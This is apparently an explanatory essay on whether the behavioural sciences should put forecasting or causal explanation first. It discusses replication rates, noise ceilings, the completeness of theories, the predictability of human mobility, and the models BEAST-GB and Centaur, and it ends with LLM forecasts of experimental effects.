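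Del Giudice replies that the disagreement is no evidence either way. If two regions nearly always grow together, one model may use the first and another the second, with almost no loss of accuracy. Some of the disagreement may also have come from the further set of forecasting models that the researchers used to find out what the original five relied on. The team acknowledged these problems in a revised paper and changed part of the analysis.

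Del Giudice finds the same error in an argument about emotions by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Several teams had trained models to identify people's emotions from brain scans, but the patterns that worked in one study did not work in the others. Barrett counted this as strong support for her theory that emotions have no fixed signatures in the brain. Del Giudice says her theory may be right, but forecasting models would probably differ in this way even if it were wrong. Bowers and colleagues make a related objection to treating Centaur as a theory of the mind merely because it predicts people's choices.

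Del Giudice is warning about how researchers draw inferences, and he accepts that one who commits the fallacy may still reach a true conclusion. He also accepts that the conflict between prediction and explanation is often mild. Regularisation distorts estimates less when samples are large, and simple models that people can read often predict about as well as opaque ones when the predictors are meaningful. He recommends comparing many accurate models, or fitting one model to forecast and another to explain. But neither remedy identifies causes, and he thinks researchers need to reason about causes explicitly to do that.

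### Explanations that nobody has tested

Those who put forecasting first can reply that if a model that predicts well may be wrong about causes, we have even less reason to trust a theory that has never predicted anything new. Douglas thinks that philosophers neglected prediction after they gave up the symmetry thesis. She regards explanations that generate no new predictions as scientifically suspect, and argues that new predictions are a check on our imagination. She counts a claim about the distant past as a prediction if the person making it has not yet seen the evidence, so a theory about extinct species can pass her test.

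Many published findings in the behavioural sciences fail when tested again. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. They found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55%. Their samples were large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the size first reported. If all the original effects had been real and that large, far more than 55% should have replicated. An earlier project repeated 100 psychology studies and matched the original results in 39% of cases, according to The New York Times (2026).

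The success rate depends on how success is measured. Tyner and colleagues used thirteen measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. A failed replication also doesn't prove that the original effect was imaginary. The team had chosen only positive results, and luck helps make results positive, so the effects were likely to look somewhat weaker when tested again, just as pilots tend to do worse after an excellent flight. An effect may also be real but smaller than first reported.

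Still, a psychologist is in a weak position to insist that explanation come first if the effect being explained may not exist. Bzdok and Ioannidis add that more than 50 years of research into the biology of the brain have firmly established relatively few causes of disease and produced few reliable biological markers for most mental disorders. Requiring explanations first might therefore delay clinical forecasts for a long time.

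The other side can partly answer this. Replicating a randomised experiment means forecasting what will happen when someone intervenes, which requires knowledge of a cause. The low success rates are therefore a reason to test causal claims better, not to stop making them. Replication alone can't confirm an explanation either, because pilots would keep doing worse after praise each time the observation was repeated, even though the instructors' explanation is wrong.

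### Combining the two

Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and their co-authors took a middle position in 2021, in the paper that divides modelling into four kinds. They ask whether a researcher is mainly interested in particular causes or in the outcome, and whether conditions stay the same or someone changes them. The imaginary school could do all four:

| Main interest | Conditions stay the same | Someone intervenes, or conditions change |
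|---|---|---|
| Particular features or causes | Describing: find that pupils with diaries passed more often last year | Explaining: give diaries to randomly chosen pupils and estimate the effect |
| The outcome | Predicting: forecast which of next year's pupils will fail | Integrative modelling: forecast how many pupils will pass at another school after it introduces tutoring |

An experiment may correctly identify a cause whose effect is too small to forecast much, and a purely predictive model may fail at another school. Researchers who use integrative modelling try to overcome both weaknesses by basing the forecast on what they know about causes. The behaviourists did something similar when they predicted preference reversal and then tested the prediction.

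Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped develop the mathematics of causation, suggested in a comment on Breiman's essay that researchers could use a causal model to decide what to compare, and then predict with an algorithm, even one that nobody can interpret. In the school, the causal model would lead them to compare pupils with the same motivation, and the algorithm would estimate each group's chance of passing. Researchers could then use the most accurate methods without inferring causes from them, but a wrong causal model would still lead to wrong conclusions about interventions.

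Integrative modelling is still rare, according to Watts's Computational Social Science Lab, so the case for it rests more on its logic than on a record of success. Hofman and his co-authors want researchers to test their models in more than one setting, to alternate between explaining and predicting, and to state which of the four kinds of modelling each study uses. They also want researchers who build predictive models to publish their analysis plans in advance, as many experimenters do, and those who study causes to work on a shared problem with a common score, as the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did.

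## Whether the unpredicted remainder lies in people or in what is measured

The best entries in the Fragile Families Challenge left about 80% of the variation in teenagers' grades unpredicted. Across hundreds of outcomes, the models that Cantrell and colleagues built typically left more than 95% unpredicted. A behaviourist will attribute this to conditions that nobody recorded. Someone who thinks that individual lives are mostly unpredictable may attribute much of it to chance, which no survey could record. The behaviourist would therefore expect better data to improve predictions more.

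### Why forecasts of teenagers' grades failed

For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study used in the Challenge. They deliberately included many teenagers whose grades at 15 were far above or below the winning model's forecast, and the main interviewer did not know which teenagers these were.

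Some forecasts may have failed because of missing variables. The model predicted that a girl called Lola would average 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 4, and she averaged 3.75. When she was young and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. The survey recorded none of this help.

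Poor measurement may explain other failures. When an interviewer asked Hennessey at age 9 how close she felt to her mother, she chose the lowest of four answers, "not very close". Years later she described a mother who ignored her, fought with her and sometimes called the police. Her answer did not distinguish her from children whose relationships with their mothers were merely cool. The model predicted an average of 2.71, and she got 1.25.

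Some important events happened too late for any survey at age 9 to record. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. He averaged 1.75 that term, against a forecast of 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

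A model can also have the right variables but too little data to learn how they relate to the outcome. Even if all 12,942 variables in the Challenge had been yes-or-no answers, they would have allowed 2^12,942 combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and let them interact only in pairs, the model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 families.

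Finally, outcomes may vary even among people whose recorded conditions are all the same. Lundberg and his co-authors call this variation irreducible error. It corresponds to the noise part of a forecast's expected error. They group the other two parts, bias and variance, as learning error. Recruiting more families reduces only the learning error. Asking more questions reduces the irreducible error but may increase the learning error, because the model then has more to learn.

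Irreducible error here includes the effects of things the survey did not record, so "irreducible" does not mean random. Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's fights with her mother both add to this error, although a longer survey could have asked about them. Bella's father's death had an obvious effect on her life, but it also adds to the error because it happened after the last interview.

The interviews can't show how much each source of error contributed, because people readily find reasons for what has already happened, and many children lose a parent without failing at school. But Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts. The important factors seemed to differ from family to family. One boy's landlord, for example, built a gym in the basement so that the boy could pursue his interest in fitness. Even if everything in these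 lives had a cause, as a behaviourist would say, researchers might never record enough of the causes to predict how they would turn out.

### Noise ceilings

Suppose Maria orders coffee on 70% of her visits to a café and tea on the rest, and nothing a forecaster knows distinguishes one visit from another. His best strategy is to predict coffee every time, which will be right 70% of the time, so 70% is the noise ceiling for single orders. If he imitates her by predicting tea on 30% of visits, he will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

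The share of her orders that are coffee is much easier to predict over many visits. If each order is independent of the others, the share over 100 visits has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. A forecast of 70% will be within 5 points of the actual share about three times in four.

The ceiling depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on Maria. If he discovers that she orders tea whenever she has slept badly, and he can find out how she slept, the ceiling on single orders rises to 100%. A low ceiling therefore shows that a particular set of records can't support better forecasts, not that her choices are random.

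Researchers can estimate a ceiling on predictive accuracy by checking how well people's answers agree. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) collected ratings of how safe people would feel in the places shown in images. When each image's ratings were repeatedly split into two random halves, the averages of the halves correlated at 0.356. A standard correction for using only half the ratings gives a reliability of 0.525 for the full average. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability, or about 0.72 (the paper reports 0.737). Even a model that perfectly predicted the average rating from an unlimited number of people could correlate only that well with the average ratings in the study.

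Their own model reached 0.262, so disagreement among raters accounts for only part of its shortfall. For single ratings, which had a reliability of 0.138, the ceiling would be only about 0.37. But that ceiling applies to a model that makes the same forecast for everyone. Some people may feel unsafe almost anywhere, so a model that took account of who was rating could exceed the ceiling.

### Completeness

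A theory that predicts poorly may be a bad theory, or it may already be close to the ceiling. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a way to tell:

completeness = (error of a simple guess − error of the theory) ÷ (error of a simple guess − lowest achievable error)

A theory scores 0% if it does no better than the simple guess, and 100% if nobody could do better with the same information.

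To estimate the lowest achievable error, they used a lookup table. In one of their data sets, 179 students in Zurich considered the same 50 lotteries and stated the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each one. For each lottery, the table predicts the average answer in the data reserved for building models. With nearly 180 answers per lottery, it is hard to improve on that average without knowing more about the students.

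In another data set, people invented sequences of eight coin tosses that were meant to look random. The task was to predict the eighth toss from the first seven.

| | Value of a lottery | Eighth "coin toss" |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error of a simple guess | 103.81 | 0.2500 |
| Squared error of the best theory tested | 67.38 | 0.2492 |
| Squared error of the lookup table | 65.58 | 0.2441 |
| Share of the simple guess's error that the table removes | 37% | 2.4% |
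| Completeness of the best theory | 95% | 14% |

The best theory for the lotteries was cumulative prospect theory, developed by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people can give too much or too little weight to probabilities. It removed only 35% of the error of the simple guess, but that was 95% of the reduction possible using the prizes and their probabilities alone. The best theory for the coin tosses missed most of the available pattern, though that pattern was very slight.

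A high completeness score can make a theory look better than it is. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) warn that a theory flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour would score well without telling us much. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) adds that the measure scores the best-fitting version of a theory, which nobody could have written down before seeing data. The 95% figure also comes from testing the theory on different answers to the same lotteries that the researchers had used to fit it, so it doesn't show how well the theory would predict answers to unfamiliar lotteries.

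At least some of the lookup table's remaining error probably comes from lasting differences between people rather than chance. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, and gave each group its own table. The error fell from 65.58 to 55.45, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of answers. The students valued each lottery only once, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed if the researchers had asked again.

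The same goes for the coin tosses. The table pooled everyone's sequences, and a forecaster who learned each person's habits, as Shannon's machine was designed to do, might find more of a pattern.

Nobody can build such a table for the families in the Fragile Families study, because no two of them gave the same answers to all of its thousands of questions. Researchers who study people's lives therefore cannot directly measure how accurate their forecasts could be.

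### What averaging recovers

Averaging over many acts partly avoids the limit on predicting single ones. In 1979, the psychologist Seymour Epstein used averaging to answer the claim, made famous by Mischel, that personality rarely correlates more than about 0.3 with behaviour. Epstein argued that a single act is a poor measure of a person because so many accidents affect it.

For example, suppose that people's single acts of some kind, such as how much they talk at one meal, correlate at 0.2 from one occasion to another. We can then treat 20% of the variation in single acts as lasting differences between people and 80% as accidents of the occasion. Averaging 20 acts leaves the lasting differences at 0.2 but divides the accidental part by 20, from 0.8 to 0.04. Lasting differences now make up 0.2 ÷ 0.24, or 83%, of the variation, and two such averages will correlate at about 0.83. The general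 formula, for k acts that correlate at r with one another, is:

correlation between two averages = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

A personality score also becomes more useful as a forecaster averages more acts. The last column of the table assumes that the score correlates at 0.3 with a single act:

| Acts in each average | Correlation between two averages | Correlation between the personality score and an average |
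|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.66 |

The same score that accounts for 9% of the variation in single acts would account for about 37% of the variation in averages of 20 acts.

Epstein found this pattern in four studies, which used self-reports, ratings by others and direct records of behaviour. In each kind of data, measurements from one day agreed poorly with those from another, but agreement rose as he averaged over more days. Epstein and later researchers have often found that people's averages over several days correlate at around 0.9 with their averages over several other days.

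People's phone habits are distinctive too. *Behavioral Consistency in the Digital Age* (2022) analysed 28,692 days of smartphone use by 780 people. A model trained on six days of each person's use correctly identified the person in new data 38.5% of the time, based on how long they had used each app. Random guessing would be correct about 0.13% of the time.

These results rebut the claim that people have no lasting traits, but they don't refute two of Mischel's points. First, a person can be stable over time without being consistent across situations. Someone may talk a lot at meals year after year and still say little in class. Second, averaging doesn't help forecast a single act. In the example, a forecaster who knew each person's long-run average exactly would still account for only 20% of the variation in what people do on one occasion.

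Averaging also doesn't reveal what the accidents were, because it cancels the effects of a bad night's sleep just as well as it would cancel truly random events in the brain.

### Where people will be in an hour

In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) reported a much higher ceiling for predicting where people go. They used three months of mobile phone records from 50,000 people, which showed the nearest phone mast each time a person used the phone. Each mast covered about 3 square kilometres. The researchers concluded that no method could predict a typical person's location in the next hour more than 93% of the time.

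They began by estimating the entropy of each person's movements, which measures how uncertain the next location remains to someone who knows all the earlier ones. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. A person who moved at random among 64 places would have an entropy of 6 bits. The usual figure was about 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing at random between 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.7, places. They then used a result from information theory, Fano's inequality, to find the highest possible share of correct forecasts, p:

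entropy = H(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(N − 1)

N is the number of places the person visits, and H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. With N = 64 and p = 0.93, the right-hand side is 0.37 + 0.42, or about 0.8 bits, which matches the usual figure. Nobody in the sample had a limit below 80%.

Northeastern University, where the researchers worked, publicised the study under the headline *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010). The headline overstates the result, because the study covered only people's locations and the researchers made no forecasts. The 70% that Hofman, Sharma and Watts cite comes from the same records and is how often people were at their usual place for that hour of the week. At night the figure was 90%. The best possible method would therefore score somewhere between 70% and 93% overall.

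Most of this predictability comes from people staying where they are. Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, studied 604 people, mostly students, in Copenhagen. They estimated that hourly forecasts over areas of about the same size could be right at most 95.5% of the time, but predicting that people would not move was already right 88.3% of the time. When they ignored how long people stayed and predicted only where they would go next, the limit fell to 71.1%, and a simple model that predicted each person's most common next move was right 39.8% of the time. People were harder to predict if they chose among more places, but not if they travelled further.

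The limits are estimates, and researchers have revised them in both directions. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (2016) describes later work that lowered the 93% limit to between 81% and 85% by considering only places within a person's reach. In *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility*, Han, Sun and Zheng (2018) applied a version of the entropy method to car journeys and got a limit of about 82%. This was too low, because a neural network had already predicted the next stretch of road with 87.8% accuracy. The method relies on detecting repeated sequences, and it detects too few of them in short records, which makes people seem less predictable than they are.

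Even a perfectly estimated limit on predictability would be little evidence of how random people's movements are, because it applies only to forecasts based on their past locations. If Maria goes to the dentist on Thursday for the first time in a year, a forecaster with her diary could predict the visit, even though one with only her phone records could not.

### Chance in having a child

Researchers have estimated how much chance contributes to at least one major life event. In the Dutch competition to predict births, the small survey produced better predictions than the vast registers, largely because it included people's intentions. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on a sample as small as the survey's, its F1 score dropped from 0.59 to 0.50, so the survey's advantage was larger when the amounts of data were similar.

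The registers also contained information that the survey lacked. Among people with both kinds of record, adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68. Missing variables clearly caused some of the error in both models.

But a couple who decide to have a baby can't decide when they will conceive. To estimate how much this matters, the researchers simulated a population whose members had the ages, partners and intentions of real women in the survey. Simulated people who had a partner and wanted a child tried to conceive every month, with a chance of success that depended partly on their age. Some pregnancies ended in miscarriage, and some births resulted from contraceptive failure. The researchers then trained a model on age, partnership and intentions. Because only these three things and chance affected births in the simulation, any errors the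 model made had to come from chance.

The simulated survey gave an F1 score of 0.94 if contraceptive failure causes 1% of births and 0.86 if it causes 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. The best real survey model scored 0.76. By this estimate, chance in conception and pregnancy accounts for roughly a quarter to three-fifths of the gap between that model and a perfect score of 1. The rest must come from imperfect data and methods or from other kinds of chance.

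The simulation may exaggerate the role of chance, because some of what it treats as luck depends on genes and health, which researchers could in principle measure. But predicting the month of conception might require data on individual cells, which nobody is likely to have for a whole population. The simulation may also understate chance, because it assumes that people never change their minds and leaves out luck in finding a partner or keeping a job. In the real survey, 12 of 337 women who had a partner and did not expect another child had one within three years.

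### Choices that may really be random

Conception depends partly on biology, so luck in conceiving doesn't show whether people's decisions are random. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for randomness in decisions themselves. They pooled records of 169,376 short games that 1,392 people had played with two slot machines. One machine paid more on average, but the players did not know which. The experimenters dictated the first four plays of each game, and the player then had either one free choice or six.

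A player with one free choice has no reason to learn more about the machines and should usually take the one that looks better. With six free choices, the other machine can be worth trying first, in case it is better. Players' first free choices were more variable when they had six. The standard model has only three adjustable numbers for each player and treats most of this extra variability as noise. Luo and his co-authors wanted to know whether neural networks could find a pattern in it.

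| Correct forecasts of the first free choice | Games with one free choice | Games with six |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, fitted to each player | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Neural networks that knew who was playing (average) | 81.9% | 75.9% |

The networks captured some structure that the standard model had missed, and they improved the forecasts by about two percentage points in both kinds of game. If the extra variability had been a pattern too complicated for the standard model, the networks should have improved the forecasts more in the games with six choices. Giving the networks information about what had happened in earlier games did not close the gap either.

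The gap narrowed from 11.3 points to 7.5 when the researchers used only each player's first game. They suggest that the networks had recovered some of the hidden structure. That seems doubtful, because in this comparison the networks were less accurate than the standard model in both kinds of game. The gap narrowed only because their accuracy fell further in the games with one choice.

The paper's title goes further than its evidence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record where players were looking, whether they were fidgeting or how bored they were, any of which could have affected a choice. When a player finds both machines about equally attractive, even a small unrecorded influence could decide the choice, and this may happen more often when exploring is worthwhile.

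An earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues came closer to holding conditions constant by giving players exactly the same game more than once. Players tended to repeat their choices, so some of the variability was consistent, but a substantial part remained unexplained. The repetition was imperfect, because players had more experience the second time and might have changed strategy.

The amount of variability is fairly predictable. Players became easier to predict as their six choices ran out and there was less to gain from exploring. A forecaster may therefore know when someone is likely to be hard to predict, even without knowing which machine that person will choose.

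Luo and his co-authors propose recording eye movements, fidgeting, pupil size and heart rate in future experiments. If these measurements made the unpredicted behaviour predictable, much of its apparent randomness would have come from not measuring enough. If they didn't, a behaviourist could still suspect some other unrecorded cause, but would have less reason to expect more recording to help.

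## Whether forecasts made without a theory hold up in new conditions

Luo and colleagues trained neural networks that predicted choices between two slot machines slightly better than the standard model, without any theory of why people explore. But they tested the networks only on more games of the same kind. People who put explanation first expect models without a theory to fail when the task or the setting changes. Other researchers have tested this expectation for single choices in experiments and for the effects of interventions.

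### A theory inside a learning algorithm

Many of the tests concern gambles, such as a choice between $3 for certain and an 80% chance of $4. The psychologist Ido Erev and his colleagues created BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a model of such choices. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) explains that BEAST simulates many people, each of whom values an option by adding its expected value (its average payoff over many plays), the average of up to three imagined outcomes, and random noise.

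In BEAST, people can imagine an outcome in four ways. They can draw it with its true probability, treat all outcomes as equally likely, notice only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss, or expect the worst. The gamble above has an expected value of 3.20. Someone who imagines winning adds 4 to this, values the gamble at 7.20, and prefers it to the certain 3 dollars, which are worth 3 + 3, or 6. Someone who imagines losing adds nothing, values the gamble at 3.20, and takes the certain money.

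If each simulated person imagines one outcome and we ignore the noise, 80% of those who use the true probabilities choose the gamble, compared with 50% of those who treat the outcomes as equally likely and none of those who expect the worst. BEAST's forecast is the share of all simulated people who choose the gamble.

*On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) contrasts the BEAST model with prospect theory. Prospect theory assumes that people believe the odds they are given and judge each option separately. BEAST assumes that people doubt the description of the options and choose as if they were recalling how similar choices had turned out.

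Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, combined BEAST with gradient boosting to make BEAST-GB. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The algorithm receives the payoffs and probabilities of both options, BEAST's forecast, and some hand-made features based on BEAST's assumptions. One such feature is the chance that one option will pay more than the other, which is 80% for the gamble above. The algorithm then uses data to learn where BEAST's forecast needs correcting.

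BEAST-GB won a 2018 competition that Plonsky, Erev and others organised. The organisers published people's choices in 210 problems, and competitors submitted 20 models to forecast the choices in 60 new problems. In an earlier draft with the same title, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) scored each model by how many people a forecaster would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did.

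| Entry | Rank | Score (number of people) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST-GB | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best entry without machine learning, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry without any behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The gap between the top two entries could easily be due to chance, but the entry without a theory was significantly worse than the winner. BEAST-GB's forecasts correlated at 0.963 with those of BEAST, so the algorithm mostly made small corrections to the theory's forecasts.

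The competition favoured theory in some ways. Only one team tried to do without it, and the organisers, who included creators of BEAST, had published two BEAST-based models that other teams could build on. A model that starts without a theory will also have high variance when it has only 210 problems to learn from.

The 2025 paper partly answers the point about scarce data, because on two large data sets BEAST-GB predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of other behavioural models. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* describes how another team made BEAST itself easier to train. On the largest public set of such choices, their version predicted about as well as deep neural networks, and researchers can still interpret it in psychological terms.

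Not every theory helps this much. Cumulative prospect theory had done well on the Zurich lotteries it was fitted to, but when Plonsky and colleagues tested it on 48 unfamiliar problems from the competition, it scored about 7 people, compared with 15 for BEAST. Giving its forecasts to a learning algorithm as an extra feature raised the score only to 7.6.

### From the laboratory to the internet

New gambles from the same experiment are only a small change in conditions. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), Thomas, Straub and colleagues tested a larger change by training models on one data set and testing them on another. One contained choices on 150 problems by 446 people in university laboratories in Israel. The other was much larger, with choices on more than 13,000 problems by paid online workers. The table shows their results, converted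 into each model's typical error in forecasting the percentage of people who choose a gamble.

| Model | Error in the laboratory (points) | Error online (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST alone | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Network trained on BEAST's forecasts, then laboratory choices | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Network trained on online choices only | 13.9 | 11.4 |
| Network trained on BEAST's forecasts, then online choices | 11.7 | 10.0 |

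The error of the network trained on laboratory choices more than doubled when it predicted online choices. The network trained only on online choices had far more data, but it predicted laboratory choices less accurately than BEAST alone. Training a network on artificial choices generated by BEAST before training it on the online ones reduced its errors in both settings. But BEAST's error also rose online, from 9.9 to 15.9 points, even though it is based on a theory.

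Thomas and colleagues then looked for the gambles on which the networks disagreed most. In many of these, one option was clearly better because it was at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more. Usually between 84% and 100% of people chose such an option in the laboratory, compared with 62% to 97% online.

The researchers suspected that online workers were choosing less carefully. To adjust the predictions of the network trained on laboratory choices, they assumed that some online workers guess at random while the rest choose like laboratory participants, but less consistently. The model fit best with 28% of workers guessing. Under this model, if 90% of laboratory participants choose an option, about 72% of online workers will. The correction cut the network's online error from 16.6 points to 12.4, close to the 11.4 of the network trained only on online choices.

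The correction was a success for theory, but not quite a forecast, because the researchers estimated the amount of guessing and inconsistency from the online choices. Nobody could have made the same correction with only the laboratory data. It also raised the network's error in the laboratory from 7.3 points to 12.0, so a forecaster has to know which kind of participant to expect. However, the theory needed only two new numbers, while retraining a network used choices from thousands of problems.

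BEAST-GB seems to transfer better. Plonsky and colleagues report that it forecast choices in experimental settings it had not been trained on more accurately than "direct empirical generalization", which uses the choices observed in one setting as the forecast for another.

### Centaur

Centaur predicts people's choices without a theory of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an LLM made by Meta. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including what participants saw and did, and trained the model to predict 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They left Llama's existing weights unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

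Centaur gives a probability to each option a person might choose. The researchers score it with the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. On people who were not in its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, because e^−0.44 is 0.64. The table converts the other scores in the same way.

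| Test | Centaur | Llama before this training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot-machine task with three machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | Not tested |

Centaur predicted the behaviour of people who were not in its training data better than the specialised models did in all but one of the experiments the researchers compared. It also did better when the story in a familiar task was changed from spaceships to flying carpets. Its forecasts helped to predict how long people took to respond, which it had never been trained to do. People tended to respond more slowly when its forecasts of their choices were less certain.

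The result with three slot machines is the opposite of what people who put explanation first would expect. The specialised model was based on a theory of how people explore, but it predicted their choices little better than a random guess, which would give each machine a 33% probability. Centaur predicted their choices well. However, its training data included games with more than three machines, so the task was less new to it than it sounds.

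The logical reasoning test is weaker evidence. Centaur was not trained on experiments of this kind, and it predicted people's answers better than Llama did on questions based on the admission test for American law schools. But these questions normally have five possible answers, so guessing would give each a probability of 20%. If the experiment used all five and the score covers only those answers, Centaur's 19% was no better than guessing.

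### The critics of Centaur

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected in 2025 that Centaur had not undergone severe tests, meaning tests that a wrong model would probably fail. In most of its tests, Centaur receives a person's earlier choices before it forecasts the next one. Someone who has chosen the same slot machine five times will probably choose it again, and a model can learn this without resembling a person in any other way.

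Bowers and his co-authors gave Centaur tasks on which human limits are well known. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could repeat 256. It also produced reaction times of one millisecond, far shorter than any person's.

These are failures of forecasting as well as explanation. A researcher who used Centaur to plan a memory experiment would expect results that no group of people could produce, a mistake that a psychologist with even a crude theory of short-term memory would avoid.

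In one test published in 2025, Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the description of a task with an instruction to choose the option labelled J every time. A person would have followed the new instruction, but the model Centaur kept predicting what participants had chosen under the original instructions, and was generally more accurate than the specialised models. It was probably relying on patterns in the earlier answers. The instructions still had some effect, since Centaur predicted best when it had the correct ones.

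For a forecaster this is a serious weakness, because instructions can influence people more than rewards do, as Kaufman, Baron and Kopp found.

Other critics question what Centaur explains. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Centaur proposes no mechanisms, and its method could probably model any data with some statistical regularity, even if people didn't produce them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs, so matching people's behaviour doesn't show that Centaur works the way people do. Someone who wants only forecasts can accept both points, just as Friedman accepted that billiard players don't calculate angles.

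### Using Centaur to find a readable model

In the version of their paper published in *Nature* in 2025, Binz and colleagues respond to those who also want explanations by using Centaur to improve a model that people can read. In the experiment they used, participants chose between two products after seeing how four experts had rated each one. The experts' reliability ranged from 60% to 90%.

The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, another LLM, to explain what the participants were doing. One of its suggestions was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formal model and measured how badly it fitted with a score called AIC:

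AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of adjustable values in the model, and L is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices together. Lower scores are better. DeepSeek's rule scored 181.7, better than any of the three strategies in the original study. But Centaur scored 72.5, so the choices contained a pattern that the rule did not capture.

The researchers looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. Suppose four experts rate two products. The best and worst experts like product A, and everyone except the best expert likes product B. The rule predicts that people will choose B, because it has three positive ratings and A has two. But some participants chose the product with fewer positive ratings when a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, and the score fell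 to 71.7.

The new model therefore fits as well as Centaur and is easy to understand. The experiment had too few participants to estimate a noise ceiling from a lookup table, so the researchers had used Centaur as a rough guide to how much of the behaviour a model could predict. But they revised their rule after seeing where it failed, so it still needs testing on new people. If it passes, it will support Yarkoni and Westfall's hope that better forecasts lead to better explanations.

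Erev and colleagues suggest a competition in which entrants describe their model on one page, and independent judges use the description to work out what the model predicts for new problems. A model would score well only if the judges could anticipate its forecasts and the forecasts matched what people did. Centaur would presumably do badly, because nobody can work out its forecasts from a page of text.

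### Forecasting what an intervention will do

Experimenters set the payoffs and ratings in all these tasks, so a model that predicts the choices has already learned the effects of some small interventions. A charity or government usually wants to know more, such as how a programme will work somewhere nobody has tried it. If the argument from intervention is right, nobody can work this out from observed differences between people. LLMs may do better than other models built only to predict, because their training text includes reports of many earlier experiments.

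Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, using 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, researchers show some participants a message and then ask everyone for their views. The LLM answered as many different participants, only some of whom had seen the message. The difference between the two groups' average answers was its forecast of the effect.

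The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. In a 2024 draft of the paper, GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and 0.90 for unpublished experiments that could not have been in its training data.

However, the forecast effects were too large, which can happen even when the correlation is strong. If three messages change people's views by 1, 2 and 3 points and the forecasts are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every forecast is twice the real effect. A campaign could still use these forecasts to choose the best message, but it would have to shrink them before deciding whether any of the messages was worth the cost.

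The results were weaker for 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that test many interventions on the same outcome. One likely reason is that all the interventions in a megastudy have the same aim, so their effects may differ only slightly and be hard to rank.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked newer models to forecast effects directly rather than play the role of participants. She gave them economists' registered study plans, nearly all for randomised experiments, but no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ended in April 2026, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers whose results came out from May onwards.

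| Method | Median error (SD) | Average error (SD) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Guessing the average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

If the outcome were an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points, the median error would be about 0.8 points for GPT-6 Astra and 1.2 points for guessing the average. The model's squared error was 39% lower than that of guessing the average. Some of the remaining error exists because the experiments measure effects imprecisely. Where Vivalt could subtract this sampling error, the reduction was 55%.

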